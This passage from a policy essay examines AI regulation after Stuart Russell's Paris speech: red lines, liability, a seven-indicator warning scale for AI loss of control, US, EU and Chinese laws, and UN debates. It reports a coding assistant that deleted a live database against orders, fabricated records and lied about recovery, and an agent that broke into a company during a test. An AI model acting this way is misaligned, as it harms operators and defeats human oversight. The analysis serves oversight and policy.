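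Critics complained that the call did not name any red lines. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaigners, replied that the examples were in the accompanying questions and answers, and conceded that some red lines are "pretty useless". Leaving the examples out of the main text probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it postponed the argument over definitions. The World Economic Forum points out that countries do not agree on what counts as discrimination. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission is more promising, because it depends less on local values. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, no agreement appeared close.

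### Making companies pay

At the webinar, Russell also argued for liability. AI companies disclaim responsibility in their user agreements, and he cited a Microsoft licence that limits damages to five dollars. A drug company, by contrast, would face strict liability, meaning it pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Companies facing such claims buy insurance, and insurers demand safe practices before selling it. When early household electricity caused fires and electrocutions, insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies appliances.

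His other example was Boeing, which he said had bypassed certification to rush out the 737 Max. Two crashes killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. This shows how expensive weak regulation can be, but the prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, so the example is a better argument for inspection before release than for making companies pay damages afterwards.

Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to repair, such as a customer's lost data. It works less well for human extinction, the danger Russell fears most, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue. Insurers would also have to price the risk, which requires the missing calculation. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* adds that product liability law assumes a fairly static product, while an AI system may keep changing after it is sold.

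### Tying a warning to a decision

Most evidence about AI, including the test results Russell cited in Paris, falls short of proving a breach. Intelligence services faced a similar problem in the Cold War and developed a method called indications and warning. Analysts list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as massing equipment near a border. They then watch for those signs, so that a sighting can trigger a response officials have already prepared.

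Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They published it in the month of Russell's speech. An indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** pursuing an unintended goal in secret while appearing to comply.
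- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised settings.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what the operator allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but comes apart from it elsewhere.
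- **Drift:** gradually losing safe behaviour over repeated use and updates.

The indications then determine a severity level.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together in one system |
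| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. By their account, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the data could not be restored. They count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming.

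They do not assign the case a level, and it could fit more than one on their scale. A single incident in real use belongs at level 2. Two or more indicators in one system satisfy a condition for level 3. The case also has three indicators, along with concealment and measurable harm, all of which appear under level 4. But it was not widespread, and the wording does not make clear whether level 4 requires every condition. Motive also matters, because if the assistant was merely wrong about restoring the data, as chatbots often are about facts, that part of the case is an error and not deception.

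These ambiguities matter because a government would want to base decisions on the levels. For example, it might require developers to share their records with a regulator at level 3 and suspend the systems involved at level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define the levels but don't prescribe responses or take a position on the current level. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as each level and how to respond would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result or for a campaigner to exaggerate one.

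The July break-in would also be hard to classify. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but the agent broke into a real company. To work, the scale would have to account for what an agent did to outsiders, even if its operators thought they were only running a test.

### What the laws require

No evidence connects any law or official statement to the Paris speech. AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026) records that California and New York had both signed their laws before Russell spoke.

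| Measure | Status on 24 February 2026 | Main requirements | How far it meets Russell's demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Disclosure without proof of safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in effect from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure without proof of safety |
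| Illinois's SB 315 | Not yet law | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Outside checks, but no approval before release |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models | Partial duty to show safety, some prohibitions |
| China's November 2026 statements | Not yet made | None yet, but a promise of faster legislation and safety standards | Depends on the eventual rules |
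| UN debates, September 2026 | Not yet held | None | None so far |

In January 2026, Russell said that such laws are effective only if obeying them is bound to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The American state laws don't meet that standard. A developer in California can publish its framework, follow it, report every incident on time and still release a dangerous model. SB 53 does require developers to report one of Russell's warning signals, a model deceiving them to get round their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But they don't have to report deception in tests designed to provoke it, and much of the evidence Russell relied on came from such tests.

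The RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For the smallest company it covers, that fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, far below the penalty Russell wanted, which would put the company itself at risk. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An outside auditor could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it will matter more whether the auditor could also say that the framework is too weak.

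The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. President Trump overturned his predecessor's 2023 order on safe AI, according to AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026). JD Supra describes a later federal policy that seeks a "minimally burdensome" national standard and lets the Department of Justice challenge state AI laws that conflict with it. States may have to defend their laws in court, even though those laws are modest by Russell's standards.

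#### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, comes closer to his demands. Its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring and seriously harmful manipulation, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce any "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. Makers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

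The voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act goes further. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk, including the risk of losing control, and to hold back any model that does not meet them. This resembles Russell's upper limit on risk, except that each company sets its own. The Act also adopts a version of one of his red lines by requiring providers, from August 2026, to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine.

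A separate EU directive on liability treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker must compensate people injured by its defects, even if the maker was not negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive is the closest match to what Russell asked for at the webinar, though an injured person must still show that the product was defective.

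#### China

Russell has called China's AI rules perhaps the strictest in the world, according to Stellar Moments, and he cites them in reply to Americans who say regulation would let China take the lead. Since 2023, China has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. This resembles approval before release, but the assessment mostly covers the chatbot's output, including on politics, and focuses much less on whether anyone can control it.

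Chinese officials have since paid more attention to control. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that on 14 September 2026 they released a third version of a national safety framework, with an updated classification of risks and new recommendations. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, which is close to what Russell said in Paris. However, the essay has no legal force, and the promised standards could range from a licensing requirement to a checklist.

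### The United Nations in September 2026

The red lines campaign needs governments to agree, and the UN meetings of September 2026 showed that the main ones were far from agreement. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026). Two weeks later, in the General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an international risk management framework with independent oversight. In the same debate, President Trump refused to take part in what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports.

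The Security Council discussed the subject the next day. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, summarises the positions. France's foreign minister wanted common rules and said that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand and control them. Britain's foreign minister asked for transparency from companies and better protection against accidents. China's ambassador called for cooperation that gives development and safety equal weight. The White House's science adviser said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a binding resolution.

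Some company executives who addressed the Council sounded closer to Russell than the governments did. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That is nearly Russell's first demand, but Altman then asked for common standards and incident reporting, and Xinhua does not report him calling for a regulator that could refuse permission. Bengio did call for such a regulator, with licences and compulsory liability insurance like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

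Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Russell's red lines include advice on such weapons, and this may be the easiest one to agree on because no government wants terrorists to have them. But the ban is aimed at people who misuse AI, so it would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers to pass a test.
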